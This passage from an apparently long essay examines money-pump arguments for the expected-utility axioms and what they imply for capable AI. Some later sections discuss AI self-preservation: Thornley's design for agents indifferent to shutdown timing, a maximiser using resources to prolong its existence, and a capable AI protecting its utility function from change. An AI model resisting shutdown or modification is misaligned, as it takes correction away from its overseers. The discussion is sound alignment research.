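*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses slightly different numbers to turn the pattern into a loss. A switch has two positions, A and B, and starts at A. Someone will flip a coin. If it lands heads, the player gets nothing. If it lands tails, the player gets $1 million for certain if the switch is at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million if it is at B. Before the flip, A therefore gives a 50% chance of $1 million and B gives a 45% chance of $5 million. A player with Allais's pattern prefers B at this point and pays a cent to move the switch. If the coin then lands tails, the $1 million at A is certain, so the player now prefers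 A and pays another cent to move the switch back.

| Coin | Player leaves the switch alone | Player pays to move it |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | $0 | $0, less 1 cent |
| Tails | $1 million | $1 million, less 2 cents |

Paying leaves the player worse off however the coin lands. But this player is as short-sighted as the first pizza customer. A player who looked ahead would know they were going to move the switch back, and would see no point in paying for the first move.

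Gustafsson's pump for independence avoids this because the trader again asks for money first. In terms of the switch, suppose it starts at B and the trader offers to lock it there for a cent. If the player declines and the coin lands tails, the trader will offer to move the switch to A for free. The player knows they would accept, so declining the lock amounts to choosing a 50% chance of $1 million. They prefer a 45% chance of $5 million, even after paying a cent for it, so they buy the lock. They could have had the same 45% chance for nothing by declining both offers, so the cent protects them only from their own later choice.

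This version uses the player's preference between a certain $1 million and a risky $5 million. Allais's original four lotteries don't reveal the corresponding preference, between a certain $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, so Gustafsson has another pump for them. A fair coin decides whether the player holds lottery 3 (heads) or lottery 2 (tails). After the flip, the trader will offer to exchange lottery 3 for lottery 4, or lottery 2 for lottery 1, for two cents. The player would accept in either case because they prefer the lottery offered. Before the flip, though, the player has a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing, with or without these exchanges. So if the trader offers at the start to cancel all later offers for one cent, the player will accept to avoid paying two cents later.

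This pump's only assumption about risk is that, given the same odds, the player would rather have more money. Gustafsson notes that the philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends Allais's pattern as rational, accepts a stronger principle. The same pump also works against people who avoid unknown odds. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

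### How far the pumps reach

Preferences can break transitivity without forming a circle. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar, or between two and three, and is indifferent when the taste is the same. But they can tell one lump from three, and prefer three. The pizza pumps don't work here because the drinker has no strict preference between neighbouring cups. Small prices can create those preferences. If one lump is free, two cost one cent and three cost two cents, the drinker prefers one lump to two because it tastes the same and costs less, and prefers two to three for the same reason. If they would pay two cents for the sweeter taste, they still prefer three to one, so their preferences now form a circle.

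This only works if the drinker is indifferent between neighbouring cups. If they had a preferential gap, a one-cent difference might still leave them with no preference. This is why Gustafsson's full argument for transitivity relies on completeness. His argument for independence relies on completeness and transitivity, and his argument for continuity relies on completeness, transitivity and independence. The separate money pump for completeness is more contested.

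The pumps against circles and against Allais's pattern, and the pump with the lock, do not assume completeness, however, so they can also exploit an agent with incomplete preferences. But they establish less than the theorem requires. The pump with the lock shows only that mixing in a third lottery should never reverse a strict preference. The theorem requires the preference to stay strict after the mixing, so an agent that became indifferent instead would violate it. To rule out such agents, Gustafsson has to assume completeness and transitivity again.

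For continuity, Gustafsson claims to have only "almost a money-pump argument". Someone might prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but refuse any risk of death for the second bar. If they held a gamble that gives them two bars unless some very unlikely event kills them, they would pay any sum worth less to them than the second bar to remove the risk, however small it is. A trader could therefore collect the same payment for removing a risk of one in a million or one in a trillion. This is not a true money pump because the trader gives something in return, and Gustafsson concedes that paying for almost nothing may be less clearly irrational than paying for nothing.

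A note in Gustafsson's book describes an agent that first minimises the chance of the worst outcome and considers the next worst only to break ties. This agent violates continuity but satisfies the other three axioms. No money pump can inflict a certain loss on it, yet no utility function represents its preferences. So even if every other pump succeeds, an agent can avoid certain losses without maximising expected utility.

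These examples also illustrate the two gaps that Thornley found in Omohundro's 2007 derivation of expected utility. The coffee drinker's preferences don't form a circle until somebody sets prices, yet they don't rank the three cups in a single order. And without a continuity axiom, the derivation doesn't rule out the agent that always attends to the worst outcome first. Thornley also traces the derivation's step from outcomes to gambles with known odds to a 1987 argument by the economist Green, which assumed all the other axioms in order to support independence, and supported it only with qualifications. Gustafsson's money pumps fix some of these problems, but they appeared 15 years after Omohundro's derivation and use assumptions that he never stated.

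### Keeping to a plan

The player who bought the lock could instead have planned before the flip to leave the switch at B, and kept to that plan by refusing the trader's offer of a certain $1 million when the coin landed tails. They would have paid nothing and still broken the independence axiom. This approach is called resolute choice, and its best-known defender is the philosopher Edward McClennen. A resolute agent follows a plan it has adopted even where it would have chosen differently without one. The pizza customer could do the same by resolving to keep the mushroom slice.

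The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that it can be reasonable for a choice to depend on what might have happened earlier. In his example, as Gustafsson retells it, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather flip a coin than simply choose. Once the coin has favoured Abigail, she wants Abigail to have the treat and doesn't want to flip again. Similarly, a player who has already run a 50% risk of getting nothing might see the choice after the flip as the remainder of a 45% gamble. Such a player violates independence but is still dynamically consistent, meaning that they carry out the plan they made at the start.

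Gustafsson instead attributes the mother's preference to her concern for fairness. To her, "Abigail gets the treat after a fair flip" and "Abigail gets the treat through favouritism" are different outcomes, so she can prefer one to the other without giving any weight to options that are no longer available.

Gustafsson objects that resolute choice leads the player to choose against their own preferences. After the coin lands tails, the player prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, all things considered, but still takes the gamble. The plan made sense before the flip because a 45% chance of $5 million seemed better than a 50% chance of $1 million, but neither of those is available once the coin has landed. Gustafsson holds that only the options still open should affect what an agent chooses.

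A defender of resolute choice could avoid this reply by describing the player differently, and Gustafsson has an answer to each description:

- The player's preferences change when they adopt the plan, so that they really do want the gamble after the flip. In that case they escaped by giving up their original preferences, which is what the pump was supposed to show they should do.
- Adopting the plan makes the player unable to abandon it. This is in effect a free lock, which the original problem did not include. If the trader added one, they could also charge for it.
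- The player cares about keeping to plans for its own sake. Gustafsson regards this as irrational, because having once decided on something is no reason to do it when the original reasons have gone.

The last answer is the most vulnerable because it restricts what an agent may want, which Gustafsson admits is a departure from a purely formal theory of choice. Without some restriction, however, money pumps could never show that anyone's preferences are inconsistent. The pizza customer could always claim to dislike "mushroom that I could have had for free" more than onion, and any other apparent inconsistency could be explained away in the same way.

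The philosopher Johanna Thoma has a different objection, which Gustafsson discusses in a note. Backward induction makes sense if an agent should always choose the option it currently prefers most among those still open. Criticising the whole sequence of choices makes sense if the agent should follow the plan it prefers most among those available at the start. For someone who breaks independence, these two standards conflict after the flip, and Thoma concludes that the pump argument can't rely on both. Gustafsson replies that they never conflict for an expected-utility maximiser, so an agent that has to violate one of them does so because of its own preferences. This reply seems to assume that both standards are binding, which a resolute agent denies.

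The dispute matters less for predictions about AI than for the theory of rationality. Even if resolute choice is irrational in Gustafsson's sense, a programmer could write software that picks a plan, stores it and carries it out. The software could rank plans in a way that violates independence and still never lose money to the trader with the lock. If we say that its choices reveal its preferences, so that it must prefer the gamble after tails, then its preferences are over histories, because they depend on its earlier plan as well as on the prizes. To predict that capable machines will obey independence, we would need another reason to think they won't be built or trained to keep to plans.

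### Whether such trades occur

Some losses affect coherent agents too. Gustafsson considers an infinite series of offers in which the agent gains money each time it accepts and can leave with its gains at any point. If it accepts every offer, it has to return everything and make an extra payment. An expected-utility maximiser that looks ahead will therefore stop at some point, but wherever it stops, it would have made more money by stopping one offer later, so every stopping point is a dominated strategy. Gustafsson therefore treats only exploitation, not the failure to collect a sure gain, as a sign of irrationality. The argument about capable AI usually relies on the broader standard of avoiding dominated strategies, which no agent can meet in this case.

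In 2013 Gustafsson also tried to make the argument without a trader. Someone with circular preferences over three options makes a single choice among them, and whichever they take, they prefer another. Levy replies that preferences between pairs don't determine what a person prefers among three. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, and staying at home to visiting Rome. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home to avoid the mountains would seem cowardly. If all three are available, he can go to Rome and be content, because that seems cultured and not cowardly.

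The original pumps therefore still depend on somebody making the right offers in the right order. The philosopher David Lewis, writing about Dutch books, remarked that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around", and that one can refuse to do business with them. He thought the real fault was holding contradictory opinions, whether or not anyone exploited them. Gustafsson likewise doesn't claim that the trades are likely. On his view, an agent's rationality should not depend on whom it happens to meet, so a single possible situation is enough to show that its preferences are irrational.

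That is a reasonable position in a theory of rationality, but it doesn't support a prediction. The pizza customer pays up front only if they know the whole sequence, trust their own later choices, keep the same preferences throughout and don't commit themselves to a plan. They also have to meet the trader. A customer who ate every day at a shop that sells only mushroom and pineapple would never face the choices that reveal their circular preferences, and would gain nothing by changing them.

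## Agents with incomplete preferences

If an agent could avoid every sure loss without maximising expected utility, the need to avoid such losses would not by itself turn capable agents into maximisers. An agent that always attends to the worst outcome first can do this, but hardly anyone expects to encounter such an agent. Agents with incomplete preferences are a more plausible example. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, call such preferences "ubiquitous in ordinary life". Gustafsson's full arguments for the other three axioms all assume completeness.

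### A gap or a tie

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley imagines someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. They might be indifferent, or they might have a preferential gap. We can tell which by adding a dollar to the egg. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once it contains $11, because when someone is indifferent, even a tiny improvement to one option makes them prefer it. But a dollar is unlikely to settle the choice between the egg and the album. If the person still has no preference, they have a gap, and no single utility function can describe their preferences, for the same reason as with the trips to Paris and Rome.

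A person who has no preference between two options may still have to choose one. A pattern of choices can reveal this lack of preference, though a single choice reveals little. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, counts an agent as preferring X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and as lacking a preference if it would choose between them at random. In his ice cream example, he picks at random between pistachio and mint on Monday, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips on Tuesday. On Wednesday the pistachio has run out, and he takes mint with chips over plain mint without hesitation. Together, these choices show a gap between pistachio and mint, meaning that he lacks a preference between them and still lacks one when the mint is improved with chips. The gap has limits, since he would choose pistachio over mint with raisins.

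### Several utility functions at once

A single utility function cannot represent incomplete preferences, but a set of them can. Suppose one function assigns 10 to the egg and 5 to the album, another assigns 5 to the egg and 10 to the album, and both add 1 for a dollar. The agent prefers one option to another exactly when both functions give it at least as high a value and at least one gives it a higher value. It then prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but has no preference between the album and either of them.

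The economist Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that an agent can lack completeness and still have a utility function that never contradicts its preferences, provided that it satisfies independence and a form of continuity. That function also ranks options that the agent does not rank, so it says too much. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved an exact version. If preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and a suitably strong continuity axiom, there is a set U of utility functions such that

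X ≿ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y) for every function u in U.

If U can consist of a single function, the result reduces to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. If U must contain more than one, the agent satisfies most of the theorem's requirements but has no single utility function.

An agent like this can prefer one gamble to another even if it would have no preference between them after learning the outcome. Suppose a hidden coin flip has put the egg in one box and the album in the other, and somebody then adds a dollar to the left box. If the agent could look inside, it would have no preference between the boxes, whichever way the coin had landed. But it can't look. Each box gives it an even chance of the egg or the album, and the left box also contains a dollar, so both functions rate the left box higher by 1. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*,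 defend this verdict against a rival principle that would permit taking the right box.

Preferences can be incomplete and still transitive. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) notes that economists have models without completeness and models without transitivity, but have not yet expressed a model that lacks both in the usual form based on independence. The defence of incomplete preferences below relies on transitivity.

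### The completeness pump

In 1997 the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents with gaps in their preferences, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book. The agent owns the egg and knows in advance that a trader will make up to two offers.

1. The trader offers the album for the egg. If the agent refuses, it keeps the egg and the trading ends.
2. If the agent accepted, the trader offers to take the album and return the egg for a fee of one dollar.

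The agent has no preference between the egg and the album, so it might accept the first offer. It also has no preference between the album and the egg less a dollar, so it might accept the second. If it accepts both, it will have paid a dollar for an egg it could have kept for nothing.

This agent might lose by accepting both offers, but it can refuse either one without going against any preference, and one refusal is enough to avoid the loss. The pizza customer with circular preferences, by contrast, lost a cent because at each step they preferred the option that led to the loss.

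Gustafsson still finds the case for completeness compelling. To turn a possible loss into a compulsory one, he adds a principle of precaution, roughly that an agent should avoid a later choice that could leave it worse off but not better off. That would be good advice for someone who can't trust their later self, but it has much less force for an agent that controls what it will do at the second offer, because that agent can keep the album.

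### A policy against sure losses

Thornley proposes that an agent with incomplete preferences should follow a policy of never choosing an option that it likes strictly less than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up the egg for the album will then refuse the egg less a dollar and keep the album.

Thornley proves that this policy never makes the agent act against its own preferences, assuming that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows what trades are coming, and that it can use backward induction. The proof concerns any choice the agent reaches after turning something down. In it, an outcome counts as forbidden if the agent strictly prefers something it turned down to it, and permitted otherwise.

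1. At least one outcome is permitted. If they were all forbidden, the agent would have foreseen that going on could only lead to something worse than an option it already had, and it would have taken that option.
2. The policy conflicts with a preference only if the agent strictly prefers some forbidden outcome Y to some permitted outcome Z.
3. Because Y is forbidden, the agent strictly prefers X, which it turned down, to Y. If it also preferred Y to Z, then by transitivity it would prefer X to Z.
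4. But then Z would be forbidden too, which contradicts step 2.

So the agent can always follow the policy, which is a form of resolute choice, without passing over anything it prefers. A resolute customer with circular preferences, by contrast, has to keep the mushroom slice while preferring the pineapple on offer. Thornley points out on LessWrong (posting as EJT) that an agent with gaps in its preferences needs its past plan only to choose between options when it prefers neither. Gustafsson's complaint that resolute agents choose against their preferences therefore doesn't apply. Gustafsson could still object that the past should make no difference to a rational choice, but Thornley notes that this wouldn't stop anyone from building such an agent.

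Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a more general proof. It covers decisions with chance events and replaces transitivity with the weaker condition that no cycle of preferences contains a strict one. Under his rule, the agent compares whole plans, discards any that it likes less than another, and breaks remaining ties by rejecting plans that were worse than an available alternative at an earlier point. An agent that follows the rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Petersen built the rule on one from Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, which does not consider earlier points. Petersen shows that without this check on earlier points, an agent that reasons by backward induction can still end up with something worse than it could have had.

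This proof shows that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid every sure loss even though no utility function represents its preferences. The replies to Thornley mostly accept the proof, but question whether such an agent really differs from a maximiser or whether its preferences would stay incomplete.

### Whether the policy is a preference in disguise

Yudkowsky took the role of the trader in his reply to Thornley's essay. Whenever an agent could not compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, and he didn't expect the agent to object, because it had no preference between them. This works on an agent that accepts every trade it doesn't dislike, but an agent with Thornley's policy accepts the album and then objects to the next swap.

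Yudkowsky also compared Thornley's agent to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing. The comparison is poor. Thornley pointed out that an observer can treat a rock as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete. An agent with incomplete preferences can have any number of strict preferences and pursue them with any degree of competence.

Other readers objected more persuasively that if an agent always refuses the egg less a dollar after giving up the egg, it behaves as if it preferred the album. On this view the policy does fill the gaps in the agent's preferences, one at a time, as trades come up. Thornley conceded that this is partly a matter of definition. If a preference is only a disposition to choose reliably, the agent does acquire one in that situation. But it refuses only because it gave up the egg earlier. If it were given a fresh choice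 between the album and the egg less a dollar, it might take either.

EJT also describes a sequence of trades that fits the policy but not complete preferences. The agent swaps the egg for the album, swaps back, and then declines the album with a dollar added. If each offer arrives without warning, an agent with complete preferences that made the first two swaps must be indifferent between the egg and the album, so it should have accepted the last offer. An observer could restore completeness by attributing to the agent preferences over histories, so that "an egg less a dollar, after giving up the egg" counts as a different outcome from the same egg without that history.

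Petersen asks whether a long series of choices would make the agent behave as if its preferences were complete. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, which are equally far away in different directions. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay when it started. He argues that an agent carrying out a plan likewise still has incomplete preferences, because it would have been equally content to adopt a different plan.

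This argument does not cover options that the agent had never thought of. For those, Petersen proves only a limit on how many gaps in the agent's preferences can close. The proof assumes that the options can be sorted into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options within a class and no two from different classes. The agent then remains free to choose among at least as many options as there are classes, however many new choices come up. But often the options can't be sorted this way. Someone with no preference between the egg and the album may still prefer the egg with a million dollars to both. The egg with the million would then have to share a class with the egg and with the album, which can't share a class with each other. So the guarantee applies only to gaps that no improvement to an option can close, and most gaps in human preferences are not like that.

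John Wentworth argued to Petersen that the mule example moves the problem to the start, when the agent picks a plan. If the agent then behaves as though its preferences were complete, he said, the people who have to live with it will care about that behaviour, not the plans it might have picked. Petersen replied that an agent that chooses the album over an egg plus a dollar today may choose the egg tomorrow, so we can't attribute a fixed preference to it. By then Wentworth had changed his mind about incomplete preferences, for a stronger reason than Yudkowsky's.

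### The pizza committee

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) defended agents with incomplete preferences. Its example agent keeps whichever pizza topping it already has, pepperoni or mushroom, and behaves like a committee in which each member can veto any trade. Wentworth argued that such a committee can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as they contain no cycles. His main example was financial markets. Traders won't spontaneously redistribute wealth among themselves, so a market's behavior depends on who got rich earlier. He concluded that a market can be impossible to exploit and still have no utility function.

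In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) withdrew the claim that such a committee loses nothing. In their example, the committee members are John and David, who share a pizza and rate the toppings as follows.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If those are the only trades on offer, they can never get from mushroom to pepperoni. With these vetoes, the committee avoids the egg pump because it would never make the first trade, but it also misses gains that both members want.

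The remedy is a contract, signed before any offers arrive, in which each member gives up a veto with some probability. Suppose the pair get only one offer each evening. On 20% of evenings they start with mushroom and somebody offers to swap it for anchovy. On the other 80% they start with anchovy and somebody offers to swap it for pepperoni.

| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's average | David's average |
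|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20% | 80% | 0% | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0% | 20% | 80% | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| John gives up his veto, David gives up his with probability ¼ | 0% | 80% | 20% | 1.4 | 2.8 |

David would reject the second agreement because it replaces too many anchovy pizzas with pepperoni. The third keeps the share of anchovy at 80%, since 0.2 + 0.8 × ¾ = 0.8. Its only net effect is to replace the 20% of mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, and both members gain 0.2.

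A single expected-utility maximiser might also act as the third agreement specifies. For example, its utilities could be a weighted average of the two members' utilities, with David given twice the weight of John. Mushroom then scores (2 + 2 × 1)/3 = 4/3, while pepperoni and anchovy both score 7/3. This maximiser always gives up mushroom for anchovy and doesn't mind how often it swaps anchovy for pepperoni.

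Wentworth and Lorell generalise from this, arguing that whenever an agent prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them, it can make a randomised commitment that moves some probability from A to B and leaves C as likely as before. John and David could equally be two utility functions belonging to one agent. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such gaps in an agent's preferences are unstable, because the agent gains by its own standards if it commits to filling them. They offer the argument as a sketch and list several weaknesses, one of which is that the members have to agree about which offers are likely. If David thought that 90% of evenings would start with anchovy, he would expect the third agreement to lower his average from 2.8 to 2.775, and would refuse those terms.

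Thornley replied that the veto rule is only one way for an agent with incomplete preferences to make decisions. If the agent can look ahead and see that mushroom leads to anchovy and anchovy to pepperoni, it can make both trades without signing a contract. If it can't look ahead, it never finds out what it missed, so it has no reason to change. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their committee looks ahead when it signs contracts but not when it trades, and suggest that the foresight might come from a designer, from evolution or from training. That would be a reason for somebody else to complete the agent's preferences rather than a reason for the agent to complete them itself.

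Thornley also argued that commitment helps less than it seems to. Suppose that half the time an agent must give up the egg for the album to reach an egg with a dollar, and half the time it must keep the egg to reach an album with a dollar. A short-sighted agent that keeps the egg with probability p makes a mistake with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. If the first situation comes up 60% of the time, always taking the album reduces mistakes to 40%, while an agent that looked ahead would make none.

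### Foresight, memory and commitment

Thornley's dilemma does not resolve the case in which each evening brings only one offer. The agent has no second trade to foresee, so if it starts planning only after it sees its pizza, it gains nothing by looking ahead. It has to choose a policy for both kinds of evening before it knows which kind it will face. Petersen's agent can do this because it compares whole plans, including plans that depend on chance. It would reject the plan of refusing every offer, since the third agreement gives it a better lottery according to both utility functions.

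But planning on that scale brings the agent's behaviour closer to a maximiser's. If an agent has finitely many utility functions and can randomise, any plan that no other plan beats is the best plan for some fixed weighting of those functions. The mathematics is the same as in the choice between the raincoat, the sunhat and the blanket, except that John and David replace wet and dry weather, and the weights replace probabilities. Wentworth is therefore right that an observer could describe an agent carrying out one comprehensive plan as maximising expected utility. Petersen is also right that the agent doesn't prefer that plan to the other unbeaten ones, and could have adopted one with quite different weights.

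How closely the agent resembles a maximiser then depends on how much of its future one plan covers. Suppose the pizza committee makes a new plan each week. In the first week it always swaps mushroom for anchovy and refuses pepperoni, which gives John an average of 1 and David 3. In the second it keeps mushroom and always swaps anchovy for pepperoni, which gives them 2.8 and 1.8. No alternative for either week is better for both members. But over the fortnight they average 1.9 and 2.4, when they could have had 1.96 and 2.52 by always giving up mushroom and swapping anchovy for pepperoni 60% of the time. A committee that planned both weeks together would avoid this loss and would use the same weights throughout. A committee that did not know the second week was coming could have avoided it only by luck or by settling on fixed weights in advance.

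How long visible preference gaps last therefore depends mostly on whether the agent can commit before uncertainty resolves. Memory has the narrower role of helping the agent recognize a money pump. An agent that holds the album but can't remember giving up the egg can't tell that the trader's second offer completes a pump. This seems a minor obstacle for software, which can keep a list of what it has turned down.

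Foreknowledge matters less than its place in Thornley's proof suggests. Even an agent surprised by the second offer can refuse it. An agent that keeps the egg because it doesn't know the album would have led to an egg with a dollar loses out, but so might an agent that was indifferent between the egg and the album. Petersen observes that this mistake comes from ignorance rather than incomplete preferences.

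These questions matter in practice because some researchers want to build AI systems with gaps in their preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest designing tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent only locally, so that no utility function represents them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats each act as a pair made up of an ordinary action and an instruction to shut down or not. It requires preferences about one part of the pair to be independent of preferences about the other.

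Thornley's proposal is the most developed. He would train an agent to have preferences between "lives" of the same length but none between lives of different lengths, so that it has no reason to give anything up to delay its shutdown. This gap would remain even if the longer life contained vastly more of what the agent wanted, whereas a large enough improvement would close the gap between pistachio and mint. Gaps like Thornley's allow the sorting into classes that Petersen's guarantee requires.

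In use, however, the agent's preferences are complete. It can rarely be certain when somebody will shut it down, so practically every action leaves some chance of each possible lifespan, and the agent does have preferences between gambles that cover the same lifespans. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, it will behave like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it is shut down. An ordinary maximiser, by contrast, would use resources to make a longer lifespan more likely if it expected to achieve more in one. This difference arises because the agent ignores its effect on the probabilities of different shutdown times, and hardly at all because of gaps in its preferences.

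Thornley argues that money pumps give this agent no reason to fill the gaps in its preferences, as long as training can teach it to stick to plans. He and several colleagues have tested a way to create such gaps in simple agents by giving them less reward when they keep choosing lives of the same length. The method works only if the agents can't remember which lengths they chose before, because an agent that remembered could get the full reward by alternating between short and long lives instead of choosing at random.

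## Whether maximising expected utility constrains behaviour

Even if the arguments about avoidable losses had shown that a capable agent must maximise expected utility, we would still need to know what such an agent does. Shah argues that it could do anything, because an observer can find a utility function to fit any behaviour. Most critics accept the mathematics but disagree about whether it matters, because the utility functions it relies on are very strange.

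### The twitching robot

A history h is a record of everything an agent has observed and done up to some moment. A policy π gives the action π(h) that the agent takes after each history. Shah defines a utility function over histories and actions:

U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise.

At each step the agent gets 1 unit of utility if it does what its policy specifies and 0 otherwise. Over n steps it gets n, and no other policy can get more. Shah puts no condition on the policy, so every agent maximises expected utility for some utility function.

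Shah's best-known example is a robot that only twitches. Suppose its motors follow a list of random numbers, and over three steps the list makes it twitch its left arm once, then its right arm twice. The list could have produced any of eight sequences.

| Sequences | Total utility |
|---|---|
| Left-right-right | 3 |
| Left-right-left, left-left-right, right-right-right | 2 |
| Left-left-left, right-right-left, right-left-right | 1 |
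| Right-left-left | 0 |

The observer writes the utility function after reading the list, so the robot gets the highest score whatever the list contains.

One reader worried that a robot like this might gather resources so that it never broke down and could keep twitching. Shah agrees that a robot trying to twitch as much as possible would be a threat, but this one isn't trying to do anything. If it breaks down at noon, the observer can choose a utility function that rewards breaking down at noon. The formula needs a small change if following the policy could end the robot's existence, because the robot might then score more by disobeying once and surviving to collect points later. The observer can prevent this by giving a utility of 1 to complete histories in which the robot always follows π, and 0 to all others.

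Under the same construction, someone who seems to be the victim of a money pump still counts as maximising expected utility. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, describes a traveller who pays $50 for each leg of a circular trip.

| History so far | Next action | Price | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| In San Francisco | Go to San Jose | $50 | 1 |
| San Francisco, San Jose | Go to Berkeley | $50 | 1 |
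| San Francisco, San Jose, Berkeley | Go to San Francisco | $50 | 1 |

The traveller is back where they started with $150 less, and has the maximum utility of 3. Anyone who stayed at home at the first step could score at most 2. In her article for AI Impacts, Grace imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a passenger, who isn't worried. People who buy return tickets pay to end up where they began because they want the trip, and the traveller's choices can make sense in the same way.

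Shah argues that a twitching robot could be intelligent. It might contain an accurate model of the world, including how to bring about all sorts of results, that has no connection to its motors. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but that is a fact about the people who build machines and doesn't follow from the machine's intelligence or from the axioms.

Shah makes a similar point about the fear that an AI with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe. Suppose a function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs a toe. The function is slightly wrong, but the worst result of the error is a stubbed toe. The fear makes sense for functions that get a broad concept wrong, such as what people value in their experiences, but those are a small and unusual part of all possible utility functions.

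### Describing options finely

Philosophers discussing transitivity had met this problem decades earlier. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) retells an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a guest picks one of two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for the host. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes a small apple over a big one. These choices are circular unless we describe the last one as taking the small apple and leaving the big one for the host.

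Broome's character Maurice, who goes mountaineering only when the alternative is staying at home, can use the same defence. If staying at home counts as two outcomes, depending on what he turned down, his preferences form an ordinary ranking:

1. staying at home when he could have gone to Rome
2. going to Rome
3. going mountaineering
4. staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering

But anyone can use this defence. If the description of every option includes the alternative it was offered against, no outcome appears in two different choices. Circular preferences require outcomes that appear in more than one choice, so they become impossible, and transitivity no longer rules out any behaviour.

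Broome (1993) used this in *Can a Humean be moderate?* to object to the popular view that no preference is irrational by itself but some combinations are. According to Mamou, Broome saw two ways to give transitivity some content. We could treat two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could allow any distinction, but require people to be indifferent between outcomes when nothing justifies a preference. Either way, we have to judge which preferences are reasonable, and we can't derive that judgement from the axioms.

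Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, looked for a milder remedy. He argued that nobody can reveal circular preferences through behaviour alone, because the options a person faces on different occasions always differ in some way, if only in their timing. We can still ask Maurice whether he cares about what he turns down, for example by asking if he would rather stay at home having turned down Rome or go mountaineering. Nobody could offer him that choice, but he may have a view about it. If he had never noticed the circle, Dreier considers his preferences irrational. Mamou objects that somebody else might have the same circle for a different reason, such as feeling homesick in Rome only when she could have stayed at home. Dreier's question would not detect this, so a reliable test would have to cover a great many impossible choices.

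On Mamou's account, decision theory assumes that the description of a choice already includes everything the agent cares about, and does not address whether a description is right. Filipović (2023), in *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments*, replies that this conflicts with using money pumps to justify the axioms. The pizza customer, for instance, could redescribe the last slice and deny having lost anything. Filipović argues that a defender of the view must therefore either accept Broome's conclusion or stop using money pumps to justify the axioms.

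*Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) examines how much these redescriptions achieve. In one of its cases, also from Sen, a polite person takes the middle piece of cake when there are three, but the smaller piece when the largest has gone. This breaks a rule even more basic than transitivity, which is that removing an option nobody chose should not change the choice. If we describe each piece together with what it leaves for the other person, the options on the second plate are no longer a subset of those on the first. The rule then doesn't apply, so it isn't broken, and Baccelli and Mongin call this a trivial rescue.

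Baccelli and Mongin examined whether Allais's choices could be redescribed as those of someone who wants to avoid regret or disappointment. Using existing theories of those emotions, they could either keep the independence axiom or reproduce Allais's pattern, but not both. So maximising expected utility does rule out some behaviour once we commit to a particular account of what the agent cares about. Shah's construction makes no such commitment, since it allows every detail of a history to matter.

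### Single choices and behaviour over time

The natural response is to forbid such utility functions and require the agent to care only about states of the world. Ngo explains that this is difficult because the axioms concern an agent's preferences at a single moment, between outcomes of which at most one will happen. To apply them to predictions about what an AI system does over months or years, we have to decide what counts as an outcome.

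If an outcome is the entire course of events, no behaviour is incoherent, as the circular trip showed. If an outcome is a snapshot of the world at one instant, we can require the agent to give each state s a fixed utility u(s) and to plan ahead. The total value of being in a state is then

V(s) = u(s) + the highest expected V(s′) that any available action offers,

where s′ is the state that comes next. A coherent agent always takes the action with the highest expected value. Under this definition the circular trip is a mistake, provided the traveller could have stayed put. Whichever city they value most, they would do better to go there and stop paying fares.

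Ngo has three objections to this definition. The first is that no theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. He doesn't press this one, because a very capable AI would have good reason to protect its utility function from change.

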